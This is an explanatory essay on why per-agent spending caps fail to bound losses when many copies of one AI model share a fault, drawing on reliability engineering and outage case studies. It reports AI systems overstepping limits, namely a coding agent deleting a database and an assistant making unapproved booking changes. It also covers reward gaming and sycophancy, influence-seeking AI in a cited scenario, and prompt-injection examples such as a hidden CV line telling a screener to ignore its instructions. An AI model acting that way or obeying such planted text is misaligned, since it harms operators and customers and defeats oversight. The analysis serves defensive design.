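# Limits on single AI agents and failures shared by many copies of one model

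## What a limit on one agent does, and what copies of a model share

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, reads information, decides what to do and acts through software tools such as a payment system or an email account. Companies that run agents commonly limit what each one can spend, change or reach, so that a mistake does little harm before someone corrects it. Suppose a retailer has 10,000 agents that handle refund requests, all running the same model. Each agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether to pay and sends the money. The payment system refuses any refund that would take that agent past $500 in a day, so one faulty agent can cost the retailer at most $500 a day. It is less clear how well the cap protects the retailer across all 10,000 agents, because whatever fools one copy of a model may fool the rest.

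### Limits, and the time they buy

An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task, context and permissions. The instance helping one customer with a broken kettle cannot see her neighbour's conversation with another instance. A fleet is all the instances of one model that a given fault could affect, whoever operates them. If the fault is in instructions that the retailer wrote, the fleet is the retailer's 10,000 refund agents. If the fault is in the model itself, which the retailer rents from a developer, the fleet also includes instances at other shops, banks and airlines, which the retailer cannot count.

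The $500 cap is a per-instance limit. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the rule language that Amazon's cloud business offers for controlling agents' tools, gives an example of such a limit, a rule that lets one named user process refunds only under $500. The rule tests each request separately and keeps no running total, so it would allow a hundred $499 refunds in an afternoon unless another control counted them. In a second AWS sample, the permitted user is called "refund-agent", and every copy that logs in under that name would satisfy the rule. The invented retailer's daily cap is stricter than either rule, but it also applies to each instance separately.

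The blast radius of a failure is everything it can damage before something stops it. *Blast Radius Containment*, a design pattern for engineers, describes a very similar case, in which a refund agent may pay at most $500 per run, make one refund per task and run for 60 seconds. If that agent gets stuck in a loop, it makes one wrong refund instead of a hundred. This calculation is correct for one agent, but the pattern doesn't extend it to several. The blast radius also includes harm other than lost money. An instance that can read order histories can also leak them, and the $500 limit doesn't prevent that.

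How much a cap matters depends on the correction lag, the time between the first use of an exploit and a working repair. Suppose a customer discovers on Monday at nine that a certain message makes the agent refund goods that were never returned. An accountant notices on Tuesday afternoon, and engineers have a fix running by Wednesday at nine. The lag is 48 hours, and for most of that time nobody at the retailer knew about the problem. Some damage happens too fast for any repair to prevent it. *Agent Blast Radius*, a practitioner's blog post, describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. Only a limit already in place could have helped, and the obvious one was to deny the agent permission to delete, which it had no legitimate need for.

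Operators can also reduce the number of instances at risk or shorten the lag. In a staged rollout, the retailer would run a new version of the model on 100 instances for a few days, then on 1,000, then on all of them. If the new version pays for returns that never arrived, the accounts of the first 100 should show it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a slightly different kind of staging, in which an agent's access and autonomy grow step by step. It also recommends that developers keep the ability to return to an earlier version that behaved well. However, a staged rollout catches only problems that appear during the stages, so all 10,000 instances would be exposed to a trick that a fraudster works out in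 the fourth month.

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The retailer might stop all refunds when the hour's total payouts pass three times their usual level. Unlike the $500 cap, this rule applies to the instances' combined payouts, and it can take effect before anyone understands what went wrong.

### An outsider's input and a model's own loophole

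An exploit can be an input that makes a model misbehave or a loophole the model finds in how people score its work. Either may lead to a wrong refund, but they reach a fleet in different ways.

Prompt injection is the best-known attack by input, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model has to read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it works. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates the operator's instructions from a stranger's words. His example is a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. A customer of the invented retailer could do the same in a complaint, perhaps with a line stating that the warehouse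 has confirmed the return and the system must pay in full.

SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, was a serious problem until engineers found a proper fix by separating commands from data. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a proper fix. Filters for known phrases do not help much, because an attacker can reword the attack endlessly. He therefore considers it more important to have ordinary, non-AI rules that limit what the system can do even when an attacker has fooled the model. The $500 cap is one such rule.

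An agent can exploit the loophole without an attacker's involvement. Engineers call it specification gaming when a system does what its measure rewards but not what people wanted. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart. The refund agents could go wrong in the same way if the retailer trained the model on the share of tickets they close without a further complaint, since paying every claim at once would close many tickets.

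Something close to this happened in Australia in August 2026. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user did get the booking, but the gap here was in the user's request rather than in a training score.

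For someone setting limits, an attack and a loophole learned in training differ mostly in how they reach each copy of the model. An attacker has to get the input to each instance, or publish it and let other people do so. A loophole learned in training is present in every copy from the first day, and an ordinary ticket can trigger it. It may also take longer to notice, because the score on the retailer's dashboard goes up. A model that wrongly pays out $40 here and there may never reach the cap.

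### The containment argument

If operators could build agents that never failed, they would hardly need caps. The case for caps begins by granting that they cannot:

1. Every measure of good work is imperfect and every model has inputs that mislead it, so exploits will turn up.
2. People notice the failures that follow, and repair them.
3. Until the repair, no failing instance can do more harm than its cap allows.
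4. So the total harm stays small.

The first two steps have support from writers who otherwise disagree about where AI is heading. One is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people might gradually lose control of a world run by AI systems. Christiano expects society to steer these systems by proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people care about, such as reported crime for actual crime. He expects the proxies to diverge from the real goals, but writes that "for a while" people will cope by spotting the problems, improving the proxies and adding restrictions where needed. He expects this to stop working once the systems become too complicated for people to understand.

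The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they imagine an owner telling a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the owner would shut it down at once and have it redesigned. They argue that organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so a machine that takes orders too literally would fail long before the stakes were high. They also recommend engineering controls such as circuit breakers and "least privilege", the rule that a system gets only the access its task requires.

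For refund agents, the first two steps look reasonable, since retailers do audit their refunds. The second step is weaker against prompt injection. If David C is right, a repair for prompt injection often blocks one wording while others still work, so the cap becomes a permanent part of the defence instead of temporary protection for a few days.

The third step bounds the harm from each failing instance, but the fourth is about the harm from all of them together, so the argument also needs the premise that few instances fail before the fault is repaired. If ten refund agents go wrong, the retailer loses at most $5,000 a day. If all 10,000 do, it can lose $5 million a day even though every cap works.

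The premise is usually safe with human staff. Suppose a company has 10,000 clerks, each with authority to refund $500 a day. A forged receipt gets past one of them, but the next asks for a serial number, and a third remembers the same customer from last week. Because the clerks' mistakes have different causes, only a small share of them go wrong on any one day, and a spending limit on each clerk works roughly as the company expects. In the paperclip story, too, only one robot misbehaves, and people see it and change the design before the next robot goes out.

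### Why copies may fail together

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every new instance loads the same weights, so the refund agents share whatever strengths and weaknesses training left in the model. They usually share instructions, tools and an update channel too. A shared fault is a weakness that every copy has for one of these reasons, and its trigger is the input or event that turns it into failures. In the refund fleet, the shared fault might be that the agents readily believe any message presented as coming from the warehouse, and the trigger might be a sentence that a fraudster posts on a forum.

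Copying can also shorten the correction lag, because a single corrected version of the model repairs every instance that receives it, whereas the retailer would have to retrain its clerks one by one. But a shorter lag does not reduce the number of instances open to the exploit during that time.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the danger when they argue against policies that would confine powerful AI to a few developers. They write that when many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit its vulnerabilities in all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also acknowledge that a single agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and they recommend avoiding that much concentration. This is sensible advice for a policymaker, but it does not help a retailer already running 10,000 copies of one model.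 Using a mixture of models also has drawbacks and shared weaknesses of its own.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) state the worry most directly in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems operate at once. They point out that training a leading model is very expensive and copying it is cheap, so a developer can spread the cost over millions of instances. Only well-funded organisations can afford the training, which keeps the number of leading models small. If that continues, a few similar models will power a great many agents, and those agents will tend to share security holes, biases and ways of failing. Switching supplier may not remove the problem, because different developers train on much of the same data. Hammond and colleagues also note that newer developers had recently built leading models more cheaply, which would weaken the argument's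 first premise.

This argument is based on how the industry works and includes no count of how often copies fail together. The same is true of the warning in Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025). *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models prove vulnerable to the same inputs. It adds that a set of agents can be unsafe even when every agent is safe alone.

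One exploit may also fail on some copies. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents can act differently on identical prompts, because models choose their output partly at random and each instance has different material in its context. A fraudster's sentence might work on only one refund agent in ten, but if 10,000 agents received it, it would still work on 1,000 of them. A fraudster whom one instance turns down can also usually open another ticket.

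Christiano's version is much larger and has a different mechanism. *What failure looks like* describes a society so dependent on automated systems that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few systems to behave badly. Their failures add to the disturbance, which moves other systems further from their training conditions and makes them fail too. He also supposes that some systems have come to seek influence for its own sake, and would stop cooperating once they had more to gain from the aftermath than from good behaviour. The systems in this scenario need not be identical copies, and a fleet of refund agents can lose a lot of money without an outside shock, a chain of failures or influence-seeking.

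Christiano fears in the essay that people will not pay for expensive precautions until they have had a clear warning, and that if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never have a medium-sized failure to warn them. The retailer's $500 cap could have this effect. It keeps each loss small enough to write off as an ordinary mistake, so a fault present in all 10,000 instances might show up for months only as scattered minor errors, until somebody finds the sentence that triggers it in every instance.

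## Calculating the most that many limited agents can lose together

The retailer cannot know in advance how many of its 10,000 refund agents an exploit will fool. It can still calculate the most they could lose together, because that figure requires no assumption about how alike the agents are:

largest total loss = number of instances × cap per period × periods until repair

For the refund fleet, the most the retailer can lose is 10,000 × $500, or $5 million, for each day the fault goes unfixed. The retailer loses less if the exploit works on only one agent in ten, but it can't lose more, however the agents fail.

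The number of periods to count depends on how the cap resets. The earlier 48-hour lag, from Monday morning to Wednesday morning, touches three dates, so if the cap resets at midnight, each agent can lose $500 three times and the fleet can lose $15 million. If the payment system instead refused any refund that took an agent past $500 in the preceding 24 hours, the fleet could lose at most $10 million.

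The bound holds only if the payment system enforces the caps. A spending limit written only in the agent's instructions isn't enough, because an attacker who can override the other instructions can probably override that one too. The number of instances also has to stay fixed. Many operators start extra instances automatically when work piles up, and if a popular exploit brought in enough tickets to start another 10,000 agents, each with its own $500, the bound would double. Finally, the total loss must equal the sum of the agents' individual losses, which it does not when one agent's mistake makes another's more expensive.

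Insurers face the same multiplication, because a policy limit caps what they pay one customer much as the $500 caps one agent. Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the insurance broker Aon, says in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* that the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. A thousand losses of that size would come to $400 billion. One provider's error could affect many customers at once, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excluded events that could cause widespread incidents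 simultaneously.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a bounded maximum loss and independent losses as separate conditions for a risk to be insurable. A per-instance limit bounds the loss but does not make losses independent. The retailer therefore knows that it cannot lose more than $5 million in a day, but does not yet know whether to expect a loss that large every few years or never.

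### The same average, with very different days

Suppose each agent has a probability of 0.001 of failing on any given day and loses its full $500 if it fails. With 10,000 agents, an average of ten fail each day, and the retailer loses an average of $5,000. These averages are the same whether the agents fail separately or together.

If the agents fail independently, the number of failures per day stays close to ten. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the daily number typically is from the average, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 3.2. More than 20 agents fail on about one day in 630. A day with 30 or more failures would occur about once in 11,000 years, and 30 failures would cost only $15,000. The retailer could simply budget $5,000 a day for these losses.

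Now suppose that every failure comes from one shared fault that affects all the agents at once. Each agent still fails on one day in 1,000, but it is the same day for all of them. On the other 999 days the retailer loses nothing, and then it loses $5 million. If the fault stays open for three days, the loss is $15 million. (A three-day repair would triple the cost of independent failures too, but only to about $15,000 a day.)

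The retailer may not be able to use its accounts to tell the two fleets apart for a long time. The fleet with the shared fault has a 48% chance of getting through its first two years without a failure, and during those years it would look safer than the other fleet.

### Why a small correlation matters in a large fleet

Real fleets presumably lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe where a fleet lies with a correlation coefficient, ρ, which here is 0 if two agents fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With the failure rate above, a ρ of 0.01 means that when one agent fails, any other agent has a 1.1% chance of failing on the same day instead of the usual 0.1%. This correlation is nearly harmless in a small pilot.

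To see what it does in a large fleet, let σ² be the variance of one agent's daily loss, which is the square of its standard deviation. The variance of the total is the sum of the N individual variances, plus a covariance for each ordered pair of different agents. There are N(N−1) such pairs, and each contributes ρσ². So:

Var(total) = Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ² = Nσ²[1 + (N−1)ρ]

With 10,000 agents there are almost 100 million ordered pairs, so even a tiny ρ greatly increases the variance. When ρ is 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 101. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it rises about tenfold, from 3.2 failures a day to 32, or from $1,600 to about $16,000. In a pilot with ten agents, the same ρ would raise the standard deviation by only 4%, too little to notice.

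Dividing the total by N gives the average loss per agent, and dividing the variance by N² gives:

Var(average) = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as the fleet grows. The second, ρσ², does not contain N, so it is a floor that adding agents cannot lower. For the refund fleet, with ρ at 0.01, the average loss is 50 cents per agent per day, and its standard deviation cannot fall below about $1.58. An insurer relies on having many customers to make its total claims predictable, but this works only down to the floor.

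Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured such a floor among language models acting as traders. They gave seven models 64 invented market situations, averaged five answers from each model in each situation, and removed the part of every trade that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce that variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models.

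That number does not apply to refunds, because Ross and colleagues compared different models rather than copies of one, and the behaviour they correlated was not always a mistake. They also found higher correlations between more capable models, although their 21 comparisons all came from the same seven models. If the pattern holds, a retailer that measures ρ this year should measure it again after the next model upgrade.

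### What ρ leaves open

Even with an accurate ρ, the retailer would not know how bad its worst day could be. Each of the three fleets below has 10,000 agents, a failure rate of 0.001 and a ρ of 0.01. In all three, failures are scattered on ordinary days, but occasionally a shared event makes many agents fail together.

| Agents that fail in a shared event | How often it happens | Loss that day |
|---|---|---|
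| 200 | about every five weeks | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | about every 2.7 years | $500,000 |
| 10,000 | about every 270 years | $5 million |

The fleets have the same ρ because correlation measures only how pairs of agents fail together. An event that makes 10,000 agents fail produces a hundred times as many failing pairs as one that makes 1,000 fail, so it adds the same amount to ρ if it happens a hundredth as often. The failure rate and ρ are therefore not enough to determine whether the retailer should keep $100,000 or $5 million in reserve.

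The correlation can also change with what the agents read. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues filled simulated markets with copies of a single model and showed every copy the same eight pieces of commentary in each round. When the commentary was bland, every order the models placed moved the price towards the true value. When all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, only 42% of the orders from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went in the right direction. In markets made up entirely of model traders, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. A ρ measured under the bland commentary would not have revealed this. Similarly, a ρ that the retailer measures in ordinary weeks may not hold when a forged warehouse message is circulating.

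### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers dealt with shared failures decades before AI agents existed. A reactor has spare pumps so that one can take over when another breaks. If each of three pumps fails on one demand in 1,000, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion demands. A maintenance error repeated on all three invalidates that figure, because their failures are no longer independent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail at about the same time as a direct result of one shared cause. The definition leaves out chains in which one broken component breaks the next.

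The beta-factor model, which goes back to Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974), was the first that analysts applied to common cause failures in practical risk studies. As the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) explains, the model splits the total probability that a component fails into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that the whole group shares, and whenever one of those causes occurs, every component fails. The rest comes from causes that affect only a single component. Under this model, a group of three pumps therefore never loses exactly two to a shared cause.

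Applied to the refund agents, with β at 10%:

probability that all agents fail on a given day = 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001

probability that a particular agent fails on its own = 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009

The $5 million day now comes about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years, which amounts to a one-in-six chance over five years. On almost all other days, about nine agents fail and the retailer loses about $4,500. The frequency of the $5 million day is proportional to β, so the average wait is about 270 years when β is 1% and five and a half years when it is 50%.

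For failures this rare, β nearly equals ρ. The model adds the assumption that a shared event hits every agent, which determines the size of the worst day. That assumption is questionable for a fleet of 10,000. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that common-cause events in real plants do not always disable every component. In some cases the model gives reasonably accurate, slightly pessimistic results for up to three or four redundant components. With more components, it generally overstates the danger.

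Software may fit the assumption better than pumps do. Wyman and Johnson's *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* points out that hardware failures with a common cause are often spread over time, which has helped operators cope with them. Identical software in identical systems can fail in all of them at the same moment. If the retailer's agents all use a payment tool that misreads the decimal point, they will probably all overpay on the same morning.

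If a forged sentence fools only one agent in ten, each shared event hits 1,000 agents. With β still at 10%, a tenth of each agent's failures still come from shared causes, so these events must happen ten times as often to account for the same number of failures. The retailer then loses $500,000 about once every 2.7 years instead of $5 million once every 27. Its long-run average loss is unchanged, but it is far more likely to have such a loss and less likely to be ruined by it.

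The binomial failure rate model in the Commission's handbook allows for both kinds of event. A "lethal" shock makes every component fail, while under a "nonlethal" shock each component fails independently with the same probability. The original version had only nonlethal shocks, and its users added lethal ones because it tended to underestimate how often large groups fail together. This model seems the better starting point for an operator of agents, provided the operator can estimate what share of copies fail on one trigger.

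### The data that β needs

An analyst needs the total failure rate and a record of failures grouped by cause. For plants with two pumps, let n₁ be the number of events in which one pump failed and n₂ the number in which both did. The usual estimate is:

β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

β is the proportion of failed pumps that failed along with their partner. With 80 single failures and ten double ones, β is 20 divided by 100, or 20%.

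That estimate assumes that staff test both pumps at the same time. Some plants test one pump per session and check the other only if the first has failed. For the same number of individual tests, this gives staff about twice as many chances to detect a shared fault, so the same ten double failures imply that shared faults occur about half as often. The formula becomes n₂ / (n₁ + n₂), and β drops to 11%. Combined failure records from many plants usually don't include each plant's testing method, so β can be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

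The retailer would face the same difficulty. If one forged sentence causes ten wrong refunds, that is one event with ten failures, and logging them as ten unrelated errors will make the estimate of β too low. The log also has to record how many agents received the sentence, because ten failures would suggest that the whole fleet is vulnerable if only ten agents received it, but that almost none of the fleet is if 10,000 did.

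The analyst must also decide which agents belong in one group. In a later report on its methods, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that its guidance on grouping needed revision and that uncertainties in the analysis can lead to overestimates of common-cause failure. If only 4,000 of the refund agents use the German-language instructions, a fault in those instructions can cost at most $2 million a day, and an analyst who counts all 10,000 agents will overestimate the maximum loss.

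Waiting for data to accumulate is a poor plan. After two years with no shared failure, the retailer could rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only events that happen more often than about once every eight months. No single company's records are long enough to estimate the rate of a once-in-27-years event. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their records in a common incident database, which would help. They also warn that AI changes too fast for past losses to remain a good guide, and suggest performance tests of the current system as a partial substitute. The 10% in the example above is an illustration, not an estimate of the typical value for AI agents.

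### When adding dollars misleads

None of these calculations covers every kind of harm, because they all treat harm as a sum of money that grows with each additional agent and stops growing when engineers repair the fault.

Irreversible harm is one exception. If a refund agent publishes a customer's address and order history, the repair on Wednesday does not make them private again.

When a single agent can do all the damage, correlation makes the loss less likely, not more. Suppose that every refund agent has permission to delete the same customer database, and that any failing agent will do so. With 10,000 independent agents, each failing on one day in 1,000, the chance that at least one fails on a given day is 99.995%. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance is only 0.1%. Independence protects the retailer from losing $5 million at once, but here it makes losing the database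 almost certain on the first day. Neither β nor a smaller cap on refunds helps. The remedy is to deny agents permission to delete the database, as with the coding agent that deleted a production database.

Other harm occurs only when losses pass a threshold. Suppose the retailer pays both refunds and wages from an account that holds $2 million. It can treat losses of $5,000 a day for a thousand days as an ordinary expense, but losing the same $5 million in one day would empty the account and leave the staff unpaid. For harm of this kind the average loss is close to useless, and the retailer should instead ask how often the fleet's losses could pass $2 million in a day. If the agents fail independently, this will practically never happen. If β is 10% and every agent fails in a shared event, it will happen once in 27 years. If shared events hit only 1,000 agents, a single day's losses will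 not come near $2 million.

Trout and colleagues describe a threshold on a much larger scale. They suggest that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. Their precedent is the collapse of terrorism insurance after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the loss of cover halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. The trillions are a worst case, not a forecast, but the terrorism example shows how the response to a loss can cost more than the loss itself.

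A payment cap can also miss losses, because it counts only the dollars that each agent sends. An agent that sends nothing stays within its limit even if it is promising customers things in writing. The Decoder mentions a case in which a court ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its customer service chatbot had invented. A daily cap on payments would not have stopped that chatbot. If all 10,000 refund agents began offering customers half off their next order, none of the loss would count toward the $500 cap until customers claimed the discount. The retailer would need a separate rule for promises, such as letting agents quote only discounts from an approved list.

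## Finding the faults that reach every copy at once

The 4,000 refund agents that use the German instructions are one of several overlapping groups in the fleet. Perhaps 500 agents are trying out a new version of the payment tool, and a fault in that version could cost the retailer at most $250,000 a day. The retailer can find such groups before anything goes wrong by listing what the agents have in common.

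### Listing what the copies share

An engineer can take one refund from yesterday and list everything the agent loaded, read or called while handling it. The list might include the model version, the instructions, the order record, the returns policy, the payment tool and its login. She then does the same for refunds from other countries and product lines. Anything that appears on several lists is shared. Real refunds are a better starting point than a diagram of the system, because agents sometimes look up pages the designers didn't anticipate.

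Some shared parts don't show up in an ordinary refund, such as the channel that delivers updates or a data centre that two of the retailer's suppliers both rent. The engineer has to ask colleagues and suppliers about those.

For each entry she then asks how many instances it reaches, how fast a change gets to them and who can make one. At the invented retailer, the answers might look like this:

| Shared part | Instances it reaches | How fast a change arrives | Who can change it |
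|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 10,000, plus other companies' agents | When the retailer switches version | The model's developer |
| System instructions | 6,000 in English, 4,000 in German | With the next ticket | Twelve people in customer service |
| Payment tool and its login | 10,000, of which 500 use the new version | With the next payment | The payments team and the tool's supplier |
| Returns policy page | 10,000 | As soon as someone saves it | About 300 staff |
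| Product reviews | Any agent that looks up the product | As soon as someone posts one | Anyone |
| Update channel | 10,000 | Within minutes | Four release engineers |
| Software that enforces the $500 cap | 10,000 | With the next payment | Two administrators |

The returns policy page is the worrying entry because it reaches as many agents as the model does, edits to it take effect at once, and 300 people can edit it. Someone who steals one of their passwords could add a line saying that customers may keep faulty goods and still get their money back, and every agent would read it. The retailer can fix this by letting fewer people edit the page or by giving agents a copy that changes only after a second person approves the edit. Either is much easier than training a model to question the retailer's own policy.

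For the weights, the answer depends on the contract. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version, while others also offer a name that always points to the newest one. A retailer that uses such a name lets the developer decide when to upgrade the model. Developers also often make a smaller model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) raises the possibility that the smaller model inherits the larger one's exploitable defects along with its abilities. If the retailer's backup model is a distilled version of its main one, the engineer should record that the two may share a fault.

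The last row matters because every calculation of the maximum loss depends on it. Suppose an administrator enters the cap as 50,000, meaning cents, and the software reads the number as dollars. Each agent can then pay out $50,000 a day without malfunctioning, and the most the fleet can lose in a day rises from $5 million to $500 million.

### Cells and shuffle sharding

If too many agents share a part, the obvious remedy is to stop sharing it. Cloud engineers do this by dividing a service into cells. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) describes each cell as a complete copy of the service with its own servers and database, and a thin software router sends each customer's requests to one cell. The idea comes from ships, where internal walls keep a leak in one compartment from flooding the others. If a service has ten cells and one fails, 90% of requests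 are unaffected.

The retailer could put 1,000 refund agents in each of ten cells and assign customers by customer number. If a bad import marks every order in cell 4 as returned, only the agents in cell 4 see the false records, and they can lose at most $500,000 a day.

Ten cells also have ten databases that can fail. AWS says one would expect a system with *n* cells to have *n* times as many failures, each with 1/*n* of the impact. By that estimate, the retailer's average loss stays the same, but instead of rarely losing $5 million in a day, it loses $500,000 in a day ten times as often. AWS expects cells to do better in practice, because engineers can test a small cell to its limits and repair it faster. Cells also cost more to run and need special tools.

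Amazon's engineers developed a refinement called shuffle sharding for Route 53, the AWS service that looks up the numerical addresses behind web addresses. Attackers often flood such services with fake requests. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method using an example of eight workers, such as servers. If any worker can serve any customer, a request that crashes one worker can move on to the next until all eight are down. If the workers are divided into four fixed pairs, the same request can crash only one pair, which serves 25% of the customers.

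In shuffle sharding each customer still gets two workers, but the pairs overlap. The number of different pairs is:

8 × 7 / 2 = 28

If customers are spread evenly over the 28 pairs, only one in 28 shares both workers with the customer causing the trouble. Customers on another 12 pairs share one worker with that customer, and they keep their service as long as their software tries the other worker when one fails. Customers on the remaining 15 pairs are unaffected. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual servers and gives each web domain four of them, which allows about 730 billion combinations, enough for every domain to have its own.

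Shuffle sharding suits failures that are easy to detect, because a customer's software has to notice that one worker has crashed before it can try another. A refund agent deceived by a forged message reports a successful refund instead of crashing, so nobody has a reason to try a different agent. Overlapping groups would only give the fraudster more agents to approach.

Ordinary cells have a related weakness. AWS lists harmful requests among the problems that cells contain. This works when the requests come from one customer, because the router keeps sending that customer to the same cell. But if a fraudster opens ten accounts and the router assigns them at random, they will land in six or seven of the ten cells on average. If 200 people copy the message from a forum, it will almost certainly reach all ten, and it will fool agents in each one because every cell runs the same weights.

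Separating the cells therefore helps with a fault that begins in one of them, such as the bad import in cell 4, but not with a fault that was already in every cell or that reaches them all through a shared channel. According to AWS, cells are not designed to protect against the failure of something they all depend on. The router is one such dependency, so AWS advises keeping it as simple as possible.

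### Three outages that crossed every boundary

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file describing new attack techniques, and Windows machines around the world crashed. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, puts the number at about 8.5 million.

The fault had been in the software for five months, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). A version released in February defined a new type of rule with 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first several rule files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. The July file required a specific value, so the software tried to read an input that was not there, and the computer crashed. An automatic check had approved the file on the assumption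 that all 21 inputs would be present.

In the report's terms, the shared fault was the missing input, the trigger was the July file, and the update channel delivered the trigger to every connected machine at nearly the same time. Customers could already choose to run an older version of the main software, but they had no such choice for these files. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its preliminary review. That did little for computers that had already crashed and could not stay on long enough to download a corrected file, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days later. The correction lag was therefore 78 minutes for CrowdStrike but up to ten days or more for a customer. An operator estimating the lag for its own fleet should use the longer measure, which runs until the affected systems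 work again. It should also check, for each shared part, whether a repair could still be delivered if that part failed.

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the system Google Cloud uses to check that each request has permission and is within the customer's quota. Google's incident report explains that engineers added a new quota check on 29 May and released it region by region, as good practice recommends. The new code crashed when it read a blank field in a policy, but no policy used the check yet, so every stage of the release went smoothly. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the database, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, which crashed Service Control in all of them.

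Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Recovery in one of the largest regions still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because the copies of Service Control all restarted at once and overloaded the database they read from.

Afterwards Google promised to make the system "fail open", so that requests would go through even if a check broke. This is sensible for a cloud provider whose customers mostly want their websites to stay up, but it would be a mistake for the retailer. If the software behind the $500 cap failed open, all 10,000 agents would lose their caps at once, possibly on the day the caps were most needed. Failing closed would make honest customers wait a few hours for their money.

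Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. Its post-mortem traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query produced a file for the machine-learning model that Cloudflare uses to detect bots. The system rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network to keep up with new kinds of bot. The software on each server accepted at most 200 features, the model's input measurements, and normally used about 60. The duplicates took the file past 200, and the software crashed instead of ignoring the excess.

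The 200-feature rule was a per-instance limit meant to keep each server's memory use predictable, and it was set at more than three times normal use. But every server had the same limit and received the same file, so they all hit the limit together. The outage began at about 11:20 UTC. For a while the database alternated between producing good and bad files, and the network kept recovering and failing again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06.

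These companies were generally careful with software. CrowdStrike ran stress tests, and Google released its code in stages. The faults that got past them were in data: a rule file, a policy and a list of features. This data moved faster than code and went through fewer checks. The equivalents for refund agents are the instructions and documents they read. A retailer might test a new model for six weeks, then let someone rewrite the returns policy without similar testing.

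### When the model is the shared part

Those outages shared a fault in conventional software. In April 2025 a fault in the model itself reached ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something rash.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes to training, one of which rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the reward had a loophole that the model could exploit by flattering users. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

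OpenAI first tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. The early stage failed to catch the fault because it measured user approval, which the fault raised. If the retailer judged a pilot of the refund agents by tickets closed, the pilot would likewise miss a fault that made the agents close more tickets.

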